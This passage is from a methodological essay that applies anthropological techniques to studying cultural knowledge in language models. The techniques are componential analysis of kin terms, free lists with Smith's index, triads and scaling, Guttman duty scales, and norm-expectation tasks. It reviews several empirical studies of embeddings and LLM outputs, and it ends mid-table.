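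$$L \geq H - C$$

If a speaker is equally likely to mention each of the three kinds of brother in the Hindi example, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The English word "uncle" carries none of that information, so *C* is 0 and *L* is at least 1.58. The three Hindi words carry all of it, so *C* is 1.58 and *L* can be 0. In this small example, both languages reach the best possible trade-off between *C* and *L*, at opposite ends of the range. The measure may help explain why languages have the kin terms they do. But it depends only on which relatives share a word, so it gives the same score to every feature analysis of *tau*, *chacha* and *mama* and does not solve Burling's problem.

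### French family words in five collections of text

Word embeddings allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can measure the similarity between a network's vectors for two kin terms and check whether an anthropologist's features predict it. *Le sens de la famille* (Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for 25 French nouns, including *père* (father), *cousine* (female cousin) and *belle-sœur* (sister-in-law).

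They gave each word a value on five features: gender, ascent (the number of steps up the family tree), descent (the number of steps down), siblinghood and marriage. A grandmother is female and two steps up. A cousin is one step up to a parent, across to the parent's sibling and one step down. *Oncle* (uncle) scores 0.5 for marriage because some uncles are related by blood and others by marriage.

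Tanguy and colleagues then trained word2vec on five collections of text. They replaced proper names with a placeholder and stripped out grammatical gender, so that the network could not learn a relative's sex from a first name or an article. Because each training run starts from random numbers, they trained five models per collection and joined the resulting vectors. The 25 words make 300 pairs. For each pair, they tried to predict the cosine similarity of the two vectors from the differences between the words' features:

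$$\text{similarity}(x,y) = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} b_k\,|f_k(x) - f_k(y)|$$

Here *f* is a word's value on one of the features, and the *b*s are weights that the regression estimates. A father and a grandmother differ by one on gender and by one on ascent, and have the same values on the other features. If the features organise the vocabulary, larger differences should go with lower similarity. They did for every feature in all five collections, but the amount of variation they explained differed greatly. The last column below gives the feature whose removal weakened the prediction most, and the proportion of explanatory power lost.

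| Collection | Variance explained | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|
| *Le Monde*, 1991–2000 | 37.5% | marriage (41%) |
| French Wikipedia | 36.3% | gender (50%) |
| Scholarly articles | 29.7% | gender (33%) |
| Twentieth-century novels | 23.8% | ascent (35%) |
| Mixed web crawl | 10.9% | marriage (40%) |

An explained variance of 37.5% is respectable for five hand-chosen features and a network trained only on newspaper articles. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and measured similarity. The web crawl's 10.9% is poor. The crawl's mix of genres is a more likely reason than a shortage of data, because the crawl was by far the largest collection, with 1.6 billion words against 30 million for the novels. Nobody knows what that mix is, but if gender organises family words in one genre and marriage organises them in another, a single set of vectors will blur the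 two patterns.

Ambiguity could blur them further. *Fille* means both "daughter" and "girl", and on average only 41.7% of its ten nearest neighbours were other words from the list, against 95% for *oncle*. Tanguy and colleagues left out *femme* because it usually means "woman" and not "wife". Other words on the list are ambiguous too, since a *père* can be a priest, a *sœur* can be a nun, and a *beau-père* can be a father-in-law or a stepfather. But the newspaper contains the same words, so ambiguity can account for the gap only if their other senses are more common in the web crawl. Rerunning the regression without the ambiguous words would be a simple check.

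Some of the unexplained variation is not error, because word2vec learns from every context in which a word occurs, including sentences about birthday money, whereas Goodenough's features cover only the conditions for using the word correctly. An analysis could define every French kin term perfectly and still predict only a modest share of the similarity between their vectors.

The changing importance of the features is harder to dismiss as noise, since removing gender halved the explained variance for Wikipedia but cut it by only 18% for *Le Monde*. The language, the kinship system and the correct definitions were the same, but people wrote about families differently. For a language model trained on all these kinds of text, it may make little sense to ask which single feature set is psychologically real.

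Tanguy and colleagues tested only one set of features, so their results don't show whether another set would do better. Because each word appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, the pairs are also not independent, and ordinary significance tests will probably overstate the certainty. A researcher could still apply their method to the old dispute about brothers by scoring English terms under both analyses and seeing which predicts the vectors more closely, although this would show only how the network represents the words.

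### Choosing a term and writing one

Vectors show associations, but an anthropologist would more naturally ask an informant for the word. Pardasani and Singh asked language models in two ways. In the main test, they told five openly downloadable models to write a short birthday greeting or wedding invitation to a relative in Hindi, Tamil or Korean. The prompts covered 25 relations, some given only as a vague English word such as "uncle" and others given in full, such as "father's elder brother". Three runs of each prompt produced 4,500 messages.

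A program counted a message as correct if it contained an accepted form of the expected term in the right script. On the fully specified prompts, 72.29% of GLM-5.1's messages were correct, compared with 48.70% for Kimi-K2.6, 40.48% for Sarvam-M, 35.06% for GPT-OSS-120B and 24.24% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same relations, picking a term from four options. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in 90.67% of the 75 cases where it gave a usable answer, but produced the right term in only 36.00% of its messages for the same cases. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 77.92% and produced the right term in 24.24%.

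Pardasani and Singh call the difference an evaluation-format gap and warn that it doesn't prove the models know the terms and merely fail to use them. The multiple-choice test shows the correct word and requires only a single letter in response, so the model doesn't have to recall the term, spell it or fit it into a message. The model can also find the answer by eliminating the other options.

Componential analysis shows that some of the questions can be answered using only a few of the features that separate kinship terms. One asks for the Tamil word for a father's younger brother, *chithappa*, and the other three options all refer to women. A model could answer it using only the sex of each relative, though GPT-OSS-120B got it wrong. The Hindi version offers *chacha*, *tau* (a father's older brother), and the words for a nephew and an aunt. Sex and generation rule out the nephew and the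 aunt, so only the choice between *chacha* and *tau* depends on age relative to the father. A high score on questions like these does not show that a model distinguishes relatives by all of these features.

The writing test has the opposite weakness, because a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to kinship. Llama-3.3-70B answered every Korean multiple-choice question correctly, but scored zero on its 162 fully specified Korean messages because it wrote none of them in Korean script. It typically mixed Korean in Latin letters with English explanations. Excluding Korean, the gap between its multiple-choice and writing scores shrinks from 54 percentage points to about 29. GPT-OSS-120B's failed messages all contained the requested script, so its 55-point gap needs another explanation.

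Some answers scored as failures may be polite choices. Anthropologists usually collect terms of reference, the words people use when they talk about a relative, but a birthday greeting calls for a term of address, the word used when talking to the relative. The expected Hindi word for a wife's brother, *sala*, is also a common insult, so a tactful writer might well use his name instead. Koreans often address either grandmother as *halmeoni*, although the full term for a mother's mother is *oe-halmeoni*. By Goodenough's standard of acceptable conduct, a model that avoids the technically correct word in such a greeting could be showing cultural knowledge. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a wrong relation from an omitted term or a valid alternative, and no human audit has measured how often it errs.

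The study did include a useful control for one kind of error, a comparison with Tamil. Hindi has different words for many relatives on the father's and mother's sides, and across the five models the father's side scored 43.3 points higher on average. Tamil uses the same word on both sides for four of the five pairs compared, so knowledge of the vocabulary could not favour either. The father's side still scored 9.2 points higher. A difference of that size is therefore weak evidence about kin terms, but the Hindi difference is much larger.

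Korean averaged only 4.0 points in favour of the father's side, but some individual pairs favoured it by about 40 points and others favoured the mother's side by about as much. The program's matching rule may have contributed to these differences. The rule accepts the expected word anywhere in the message, even inside a longer word. *Oe-halmeoni* contains *halmeoni*, so a model that wrongly used the mother's-side term for a father's mother would apparently still get credit.

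An anthropologist who had only GPT-OSS-120B's messages would reconstruct the wrong meanings for some Hindi kinship terms. The model correctly used *dadi* in every message to a father's mother, but it also used the polite form *dadiji* for a mother's mother, who should be *nani*. It used *bhatiji*, which means a brother's daughter, for both a brother's daughter and a sister's daughter. Listing the relatives under each word, as Goodenough's procedure requires, would make *dadi* mean "grandmother" and *bhatiji* mean "niece", as in English. The analysis would miss that the Hindi terms also specify the linking relative.

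From the multiple-choice answers, the same anthropologist would reconstruct something close to the standard Hindi system, probably with more confidence than the questions justify. Neither analysis would predict the model's answers in the other format. Pardasani and Singh propose better questions, which would offer options that differ by one feature, such as *dadi* and *nani*, and would sometimes leave out the correct term. They also propose a version of the writing test that supplies the right term and asks the model to use it in a message. If GPT-OSS-120B then addressed a mother's mother as *nani*, the original difficulty would be in recalling the word. If it still wrote *dadi*, a failure of recall could not fully explain the error.

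## Free lists, sorting tasks and triads

In componential analysis, the analyst decides which words belong to a domain and proposes the features that separate them. There is no agreed inventory of rude acts, so a researcher studying manners needs to leave more of these decisions to the informants. Weller (2024), in *A. Kimball Romney*, traces two ways of doing so to the study of English kin terms that Romney and D'Andrade published in 1964. In a free list, informants supply the items themselves. In a triad test, they pick the odd one out of three items, and their choices show which items they group together.

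### Free lists and Smith's index

To collect free lists, a researcher might ask people to name all the rude things that people do in public, and write down each person's answers in order. Bimler and Uusküla (2021), in *Two Indices Are Better than One*, explain that the lists give two indications of how prominent, or salient, an item is: how many lists include it, and how early it comes in those lists. Smith's salience index combines the two. If informant *i* gives a list of length *L* and puts item *a* at rank *R*, the item scores (*L* − *R* + 1)/*L* for that informant. It scores zero if the informant leaves it out. The index is the mean over all *N* informants:

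$$S_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i - R_{ai} + 1}{L_i}$$

Suppose Ana lists interrupting, staring, queue-jumping and spitting, in that order. Ben lists queue-jumping and then interrupting. Chloe lists interrupting, spitting and queue-jumping.

| Behaviour | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Smith's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interrupting | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| queue-jumping | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
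| spitting | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| staring | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three people mentioned interrupting and queue-jumping, so the scores for these two differ only because of the order in which people listed them. Only Ana mentioned staring, but she listed it early, so it scores almost as high as spitting. With three informants, the similarity between those two scores means very little. In *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology*, Dengah, Brewis and colleagues (2024) say that as few as 20 people can give reliable information about what is salient in a culture. In *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, Major-Smith and Purzycki create many hypothetical samples from the original data and recalculate the index in each to see how much the scores depend on who happened to take part.

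The index depends on list length. The last item on Ben's list scores 0.5 and the last item on Ana's scores 0.25 only because Ben listed fewer items. This matters for language models because the length of their lists depends heavily on the prompt. People stop when they run out of ideas, but a model asked for ten items will usually give ten. Resampling also means less for a language model, because runs of one model don't represent different people.

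Free lists tend to miss norms that people rarely break. Few informants would think to list walking out while the host is mid-sentence, though most would surely call it rude. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a norm is weak. A researcher interested in implicit norms will probably have to add items from observation or texts and ask informants about them.

### From choices to a map

Once the researcher has a set of items, a pile sort is the quickest way to find out how informants group them. Dengah and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which informants sort index cards, or pictures if they don't read, into piles of things that go together. The analyst then counts how many informants put each pair in the same pile. If 12 out of 20 put interrupting with queue-jumping, that pair has a similarity of 0.6. Doing this for every pair gives a similarity matrix, a table with the items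 along both sides.

Triads give the same kind of table. If an informant picks spitting as the odd one out of interrupting, queue-jumping and spitting, the analyst treats interrupting and queue-jumping as alike and adds one to that pair's total. A full test uses every possible set of three. For *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets, and each pair appears in *n* − 2 of them. Eight items need 56 questions, which is manageable, but twenty need 1,140. Weller credits two of Romney's students, Michael Burton and Sara Nerlove, with a streamlined version that made longer sets of terms practical. Triads take more work than pile sorts, but they give a graded score for each pair from a single person, whereas one person's pile sort only shows whether two items went together.

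Multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a map. A computer places the items as points and moves them until the pairs that informants judged most similar are closest together. The non-metric version, which researchers developed in the 1960s, uses only the order of the similarities, so a pair at 0.6 has to be closer than a pair at 0.2 but not three times as close. Weller notes that the technique can recover known configurations, such as geographical maps. The technique also measures how badly the points fit the data, and analysts add a dimension if the fit is too poor.

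The map's axes come without labels. If interrupting and queue-jumping fall on one side and spitting on the other, one analyst may see a contrast between taking someone's turn and disgusting them, while another may see a contrast between offending a particular person and offending everyone nearby. Choosing between feature analyses is still difficult, but the distances rule out many of them.

### The kin-term tests

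Romney and D'Andrade gave 116 high school students every triad from a set of eight male kin terms and asked which term in each was the odd one out. Boster uses grandfather, father and grandson to explain how the answers could separate their analysis from that of Wallace and Atkins. Wallace and Atkins counted generations up and down from the speaker, which puts a grandfather at +2, a father at +1 and a grandson at −2, so the grandson should be the odd one out. Romney and D'Andrade counted only how many generations separate the speaker from the relative. A grandfather and a grandson are both two generations away, and each is the reciprocal of the other, since I am my grandfather's grandson, so the father should be the odd one out.

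The students judged reciprocal terms such as "grandfather" and "grandson" to be more alike than terms from neighbouring generations. Scaling their judgements also gave three dimensions that matched Romney and D'Andrade's features: reciprocity, distance in generations, and whether the relative is direct or collateral.

Boster thinks the conclusion is fragile. He says that if people are given "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most will pick the grandson, as Wallace and Atkins would predict. Adding "my", he argues, makes them think of three particular males, two men and a boy, rather than three relationships. Boster gives no figures, but English speakers can easily try it themselves. Weller is more confident in the original result because later researchers compared the two analyses again with better statistics and still found that Romney and D'Andrade's fitted the data better.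 But better statistics can't answer Boster's objection, which is about the wording of the question.

The students might have shared one way of organising relatives, or their average might have hidden several. In *Culture as Shared Cognitive Representations*, Romney, Boyd and colleagues (1996) took six independent measurements from each of 122 English speakers, using tasks in which people judged how similar kin terms were. They then used correspondence analysis, a method related to multidimensional scaling, to place all the data in a common space where they could compare individuals. A single shared structure accounted for 70 to 90% of the variability, and they concluded that the participants' representations were "virtually identical". Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999) extended the map to step-relatives in a sample of college students, and found that men and women shared it, as did people of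 different ethnicities and first languages.

Romney and colleagues argued that the result should hold for every domain of meaning, including animals and emotions. Kinship is an easy case, with a small set of terms that Weller says people learn in their first decade. Romney's later work on emotion words partly supports the argument. He found that speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese shared most of the structure, and that only a small part was particular to each language. Such overlap makes it harder to find a particular culture in a language model, because the model could match human judgements well without having picked up any one group's version.

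There is also some evidence that people's similarity maps reflect more than the task that produced them. Weller cites studies where distances on these maps predicted how people completed analogies, how quickly they made judgements, and which words they recalled together. Boster complains that anthropologists seldom ran such checks. After 1964, anthropologists began to build their accounts directly from similarity judgements, whereas Romney and D'Andrade had built a model by one method and tested it by another. Testing with a second method is more convincing because a map always fits the data it came from fairly well.

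### What happens when models judge similarity

In 2023, Siddharth Suresh and colleagues found that people's conceptual structure stayed much the same across tasks and languages, while a language model's structure changed with the task. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a fundamental difference between people and models. If the same is true of manners, a researcher may get one map of rude behaviour from a model's sorts and another from its triads, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

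Two years later, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a triad task to 77 openly downloadable models. They asked each model about 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". That covers about a tenth of the possible sets of three. They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map for each model. The human map came from an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people.

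To compare two maps, Studdiford and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted one until it matched the other as closely as possible. They scored the match as the proportion of the variation in the human map that the model's map accounted for, so a perfect match scores 1. They then estimated how much each property of a model contributed to this score, controlling for the others.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map, with a coefficient of 0.13. Wider internal layers and the ability to take in longer texts also predicted a more human-like map, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. Larger models had more human-like maps on average, but size was not a significant predictor after controlling for the other properties. Models trained on images as well as text had slightly less human-like maps, though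 there were few such models. When the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, instruction tuning again stood out as a predictor.

Some of this may reflect how well models answer questions rather than how they represent concepts. A model without instruction tuning may ignore the question or answer at random, which blurs the map even if the model represents lions and banjos much as people do. Two other results support this explanation. Models that scored well on a test of following instructions also tended to have more human-like maps (a correlation of 0.68). And FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and doesn't have to answer questions, matched the human map notably well for its much smaller size. GPT-5.4 is far more capable on standard tests than the open models, but its map was less human-like than some of theirs.

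The people and the models also did slightly different tasks. The people picked the odd one out from pictures, and the models read words and picked the closer match to a given object. Studdiford and colleagues report that the two versions produce comparable maps. But because each model did only one kind of task, their study can't show whether the structure in newer models still changes from task to task.

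Some evidence suggests stability within a single task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the words, after showing it between 1 and 120 worked examples. The pattern of similarities among the model's internal states after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The internal states also predicted 52% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for FastText. The model therefore seems to have a fairly stable internal structure. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the same structure when it sorts, lists and compares, and the 2023 finding is a reason not to assume that it does.

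The steering study shows that a model can give correct answers and still have a different map from people. Studdiford and colleagues asked people and three models to judge the similarity of 46 roughly round things (25 manufactured objects and 21 fruits or vegetables) by size or by kind. Without instructions on which to use, the models judged mainly by kind. Some methods of steering them toward one property raised their accuracy to the human level, but the resulting maps still matched the human ones poorly, especially for size.

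Rude acts can also be similar in more than one way. Spitting and interrupting might be equally offensive but different kinds of act, so a researcher who asks only which acts are "similar" won't know whether the model is comparing how offensive they are or what kind of act they are. None of these studies used norms. Their items were nearly all objects, and even the emotion words name feelings rather than standards of conduct.

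### Which parts of a culture come first

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) studied culture more directly, using something like a free list from a survey in which people described, in their own words, the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture. The researchers had a language model assign the answers from nine countries to eleven categories, which they call facets, and calculated each facet's share. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all older models by now, write about the same countries. Each model produced 425 texts per country in response to 85 prompts, which ranged from simple questions to requests for written content. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified the facets mentioned in every text, including its own.

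On average across the nine countries, 45% of the respondents' labels fell under architecture and physical spaces, 14% under social customs, 7% under food, and 7% under values, norms and beliefs. These shares varied widely between countries, with architecture ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan, and food from 1% in India to 14% in France.

The models covered everything much more evenly. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match with respondents also got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini didn't show this trend, and nine countries is a small sample for establishing one. The models made very similar errors, with correlations of about 0.97 between each pair. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues interpret this as a bias that the models share through their training data. They compare it to the view of a tourist, who dwells on the exotic and overlooks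 the everyday norms that matter to residents.

The scoring may account for much of that agreement. A long text about Japan will probably mention buildings, food, festivals and customs at least once, and the scoring records only that each is present. If every text mentioned all eleven facets, each facet would have a share of 9.1%, whatever the model emphasised. Every model would then fall about 46 points short on Japanese architecture, because the survey respondents gave short answers and the models did not. With the nine-country averages, models whose profiles varied independently around 9.1% by about two percentage points would still have errors that correlated at 0.97. Comparing the models' profiles directly with one another, or giving the models the survey question and a similar length limit, would be more informative.

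The tourist comparison also fits the survey badly. Respondents put buildings far ahead of values and norms, and a flat profile would give values and norms slightly more weight than respondents did. The question put "artifacts" first, which may have encouraged people to name things they could point to.

The labels could also have contributed. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and several seasonal observances. The labelling model filed this answer under architecture, events, customs and values, but not under religious rituals. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and judged 97% of the labels accurate, but they were checking whether a label was defensible, not whether the respondent would have chosen it. A pile sort would settle the matter by showing whether Japanese informants put shrines with castles or with visits to graves.

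### A test that requires the tasks to agree

A researcher could apply the cross-task check to norms by asking one model about rude behaviour in three ways. The prompts should all name the same setting and community, such as guests in Indonesian homes, and each task should use fresh runs so that the model can't copy its earlier answers.

1. Ask for a free list in 30 runs at temperature 1, without fixing its length. Have Indonesians decide which differently worded items mean the same thing. Then calculate Smith's index and keep the twelve highest-scoring behaviours.
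2. In another 30 runs, give the model the twelve behaviours in random order and ask it to sort them into piles.
3. Ask about all 220 triads, using each of the six possible orders of the three items, which makes 1,320 questions.
4. For each task, make a similarity matrix of the 66 pairs. The sorts and triads give one directly. For the free lists, measure how near two behaviours are to each other on the lists that include both, since people tend to recall similar items together.
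5. Correlate the three matrices with one another, and have a group of Indonesians do the same tasks for comparison.

Noise limits how high these correlations can go. If half of the runs in a task give a matrix that differs from the other half's, then no other task can match it perfectly. The researcher can use the halves to estimate each task's reliability, *r*, on a scale where 1 means no noise. The highest correlation to expect between tasks *x* and *y* is then about

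$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_x \, r_y}$$

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the ceiling is about 0.85, so an observed correlation of 0.80 would be excellent and one of 0.40 would be a clear failure. The elicitation succeeds only if all three correlations come about as close to their ceilings as they do for the Indonesian informants. The researcher should decide how much of a difference to allow before collecting data. Shuffling the names of the behaviours in one matrix many times shows what correlations would arise by chance.

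A model could still pass by relying on wording. "Talking over the host" and "talking with a full mouth" share a word, and all three tasks might group them for that reason alone. FastText did well with objects, which makes this a serious possibility. The researcher should reword the behaviours and repeat the tasks, and check that the three matrices still agree after removing the similarity that simple word vectors can predict.

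If the tasks disagree, the researcher can use the pattern of disagreement to decide what to try next. The sorts and triads might match only when both prompts tell the model to judge by how much offence an act causes, much as the kin-term result depended on whether people were thinking about relationships or individuals. The researcher would then have a usable map of offence, but no grounds for calling it the model's general picture of rudeness. If only the free lists differed from the other two tasks, a likely explanation would be that the model was repeating the order of advice in etiquette guides.

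## Eliciting duties and social expectations

A map of rude acts shows which acts a model groups together, but the same act can be rude towards one person and normal towards another. Most people would interrupt a younger brother more readily than a judge. So to describe a norm, a researcher also has to record who owes what to whom.

Goodenough proposed a way to elicit duties in "Rethinking 'Status' and 'Role'", a chapter in Banton (1965), *The relevance of models for social anthropology*. He started from social identities, which are positions such as uncle, professor or customer. Caughey (1980), in *Personal Identity and Social Organization*, explains that a social identity carries rights and duties only in relation to a matching identity. A bartender owes different things to a customer, a waitress and the owner of the bar, and can demand different things from each. If the customer has a duty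 to pay, the bartender has a right to the money. The researcher therefore needs two lists of duties for each pair of identities, one for what each owes the other.

### Who could stand above whom on Truk

Goodenough's main example came from his fieldwork on Truk, which Goodenough (1951), in *Property, Kin, and Community on Truk*, reports in detail. The Trukese explained many rules of conduct by saying that one person was "taboo from above" another, meaning that the first must not set himself above the second. Goodenough connected six duties with this idea. When he compared the relationships in which people owed them, the duties formed a ladder of seven positions:

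| Position | Duty added at this position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a woman to her father |
| 2 | not using threats or insults ("fight talk") | a woman to her son |
| 3 | not speaking harshly | a man to his younger brother |
| 4 | not refusing a request | a man to his son |
| 5 | avoiding the person unless they start the contact | a man to his older brother |
| 6 | crouching or crawling in their presence | a man to his daughter |
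| 7 | greeting them with the word *fajiro* | an unrelated person to a district chief |

Each position includes the duties of the positions before it, so a man who had to crouch before someone also had to avoid them, grant their requests and speak to them mildly.

A father owed his daughter five of the six duties and she owed him none, so an outsider who assumed that children defer to their parents would have been wrong. A woman had to crouch before her brother, who owed her nothing on this scale. He still could not treat her as he liked. Once both were past puberty, they could not normally sleep in the same house, which put a sister at the most distant position on a second scale that Goodenough built for sexual distance. Goodenough called the combination of a person's positions on all such scales a composite status.

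The table mixes rules that people still followed with rules they only remembered. By the time of the fieldwork, the Trukese no longer said *fajiro* and had almost entirely stopped crawling, but informants still cited the old crawling as proof that a man was "very taboo from above" his daughter.

Even current rules were less exact than they sounded. Goodenough became a "brother" to one of his informants and tried to behave as one, but people often reacted differently from how he had been told they would. He concluded that many stated rules were only rules of thumb. The scale also covers only social identities. Caughey, who worked on another island in the same lagoon, found that people also constantly reassessed one another's character. He quotes a man who expected people's opinion of a leading figure to waver after one drunken quarrel.

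### Measuring how well the duties form a scale

The ladder is a Guttman scale, a technique that Louis Guttman introduced in the 1940s. *The Guttman Scale* (1978), a textbook chapter that uses the Truk duties as its illustration, describes this kind of scale as ordinal, with a built-in check that the items all measure one thing. In a perfect scale, a researcher who knows how many duties someone owes can work out which ones they are.

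The following matrix is invented. It shows what a young woman in an imaginary town owes to six people.

| Owed to | Not interrupting | Using a title | Standing when they enter | Waiting to be spoken to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | no | no | no | no |
| neighbour | yes | no | no | no |
| older cousin | yes | yes | no | no |
| teacher | yes | **no** | yes | no |
| grandmother | yes | yes | yes | no |
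| judge | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Five of the rows fit the ladder. The teacher's row doesn't, because the class stands when the teacher comes in but uses the teacher's first name. Changing that one answer to "yes" would repair the row, so the matrix contains one error among 24 answers. The coefficient of reproducibility is

$$CR = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{total responses}} = 1 - \frac{1}{24} \approx 0.96$$

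By convention, researchers accept a scale with a coefficient of 0.90 or above, but they count errors in different ways. Some compare each row with the pattern that its number of "yes" answers predicts. The teacher has two "yes" answers, which predicts "yes, yes, no, no", but the actual row differs in two places. Counting both as errors lowers the coefficient to 0.92.

A coefficient can also be high because the answers for some duties barely vary. If nearly everyone must avoid interrupting and almost nobody must wait to be spoken to, those columns can produce few errors. A researcher can measure this effect by predicting the more common answer for each duty, regardless of the relationship. In the invented matrix, this baseline gets 16 of 24 answers right, or 0.67, so the scale improves on it considerably.

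Goodenough's Truk table covers about forty relationships and has one doubtful cell. A woman had to crouch before her brother's son, but Goodenough entered "No(?)" for whether she had to avoid him. Counting that cell as an error gives a coefficient above 0.99, compared with about 0.72 if one simply predicts the more common answers. The fit is impressive, but it is partly a result of selection, because Goodenough held that any duty that broke the pattern did not belong on the scale. A stronger test would be to add new duties and see whether they fit the pattern. Goodenough had concentrated on relatives, and he wished he had asked informants about their duties to everyone in the community.

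### A matrix filled in by a model

A model could fill in the same kind of matrix. For each cell, the researcher would name a real community, describe a situation and ask whether a behaviour is expected, such as whether a seated young woman is expected to stand when a teacher walks in. Thirty runs per cell would show how consistently the model gives each answer. Pardasani and Singh did a narrow version of this with birthday greetings, where the right kin term depends on the relationship, but they tested only one behaviour and a duty scale needs several.

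The questions themselves could produce a scale. If one prompt lists all four duties, the model may keep its answers consistent with each other, so each cell needs separate runs. Some duties are also nested by their meaning. A person who waits to be spoken to will not interrupt, so those two columns of the invented matrix would fit a scale in any town. Standing and using a title have no such connection, so agreement between them is more informative. A tendency to answer "yes" would also improve the fit, because a row of four "yes" answers counts as perfect.

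One control is to keep the duties but replace the relationships with made-up words, for example by asking what a "dorvan" owes a "pell". These words have no established meaning, so any scale that still appears in the answers must come from the questions or from the model's habits in answering them. Another control is to keep the relationships but invent the community. If the answers are the same as for the real community, the model is probably applying a general idea of deference, which may be sensible, rather than knowledge of the real community.

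Even a scale that passes these controls could be wrong, because the coefficient only measures whether the rows fit a cumulative scale. Swapping the rows for a Trukese father and daughter would leave the coefficient unchanged but reverse who crouches. The researcher has to compare the model's answers with those of community members, cell by cell, and should include relationships that go against the general pattern. Truk would be a poor test, since Goodenough's table has been in print since 1951 and a model may have learned it directly.

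### Norms as expectations

The "must" in these matrices can stand for several different beliefs. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A host may want to open a present but wait because other hosts wait and guests would disapprove. A host who learned that guests no longer cared would lose this reason to wait. People hold to a moral conviction, by contrast, whatever they expect of others.

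On this account, asking informants what they personally approve of can miss the norm. Most hosts in a town might privately find the custom silly but still keep it because each thinks the others take it seriously. A researcher therefore needs to ask informants separately what they think is right, what most people do, and what most people think is right.

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a task in 2013 that gives people a reason to answer the last of these carefully. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the one most other participants gave. Someone who sees nothing wrong with opening the present at once, but expects others to object, does best by rating it inappropriate. Krupka and Weber used the ratings to explain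 why people divide money differently when giving than when taking, even if the same splits are possible either way.

Paying participants to match others' ratings works because they are different people with a common background. Runs of one model, however, will match whenever the model strongly favours one answer, even if the prompt doesn't mention other people. A better version would ask the model to predict the most common rating among a group such as Indonesian participants, then score the prediction against their real ratings.

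### Guessing what people agree with

In August 2024, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues asked 11 language models a related question for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025). The models estimated what portion of people would probably agree with each of 400 short rules, such as "It is good to be patient", choosing from five options ranging from "<1%" to ">90%". The rules came in equal numbers from two Reddit forums, a collection of everyday stories and an advice column. An earlier project had asked 100 Americans a similar question, with 50 of them answering for each rule.

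The score was the number of steps between a model's option and the option that people chose most often, from 0 for a match to 4 for the largest possible gap or a refusal. When the prompt included a table explaining the options, Llama-3.1-405B averaged between 0.48 and 0.66 steps across the four sources, which is fairly close. Some models' scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.73 to 0.84 when the options had no explanations and 2.37 to 2.56 when a short explanation followed each one. The second range is worse than a model would score by always picking the middle option, which is never more than two steps away.

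Galarnyk and colleagues then compared each model's answers with the most common answers in different demographic groups. They conclude that the models tend to align with younger, wealthier adults. All 11 models were closest to a group under 40, to people who had never married, and to people without children, though the last two groups presumably overlap with the young. The result for income is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models were closest to those earning less than $30,000.

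These comparisons rest on few people. Only 11 of the 100 participants were over 50, so a typical rule had about five or six answers from that group, and one person could easily change which answer was most common. Agreement among all the human participants was −0.032, slightly worse than chance, so a group's most common answer may not be a view the group shares. Researchers can use the cultural consensus model to check whether a shared view exists before treating any answer as correct.

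The study also provides less evidence about predicting groups than its title might suggest. The models gave one estimate for "people" and were never asked to predict what older or poorer people would say, so a model that could predict how old and young people differ could still score badly with one of those groups. The people in the comparison were also guessing about others, so neither side's guesses were checked against how many Americans actually agree.

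### Matching strangers in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Matching other people's answers without talking to them is a skill in itself, and players often do it by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that economists had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players had to pick an option, guess a partner's pick, or coordinate with a partner, with both trying to choose the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

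The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *m<sub>j</sub>* of *n* players choose option *j*,

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised score, which is about 1 for random choices and 5 for complete agreement on a five-option question. The scores below pool the answers of three large Llama models and two large Qwen models.

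| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
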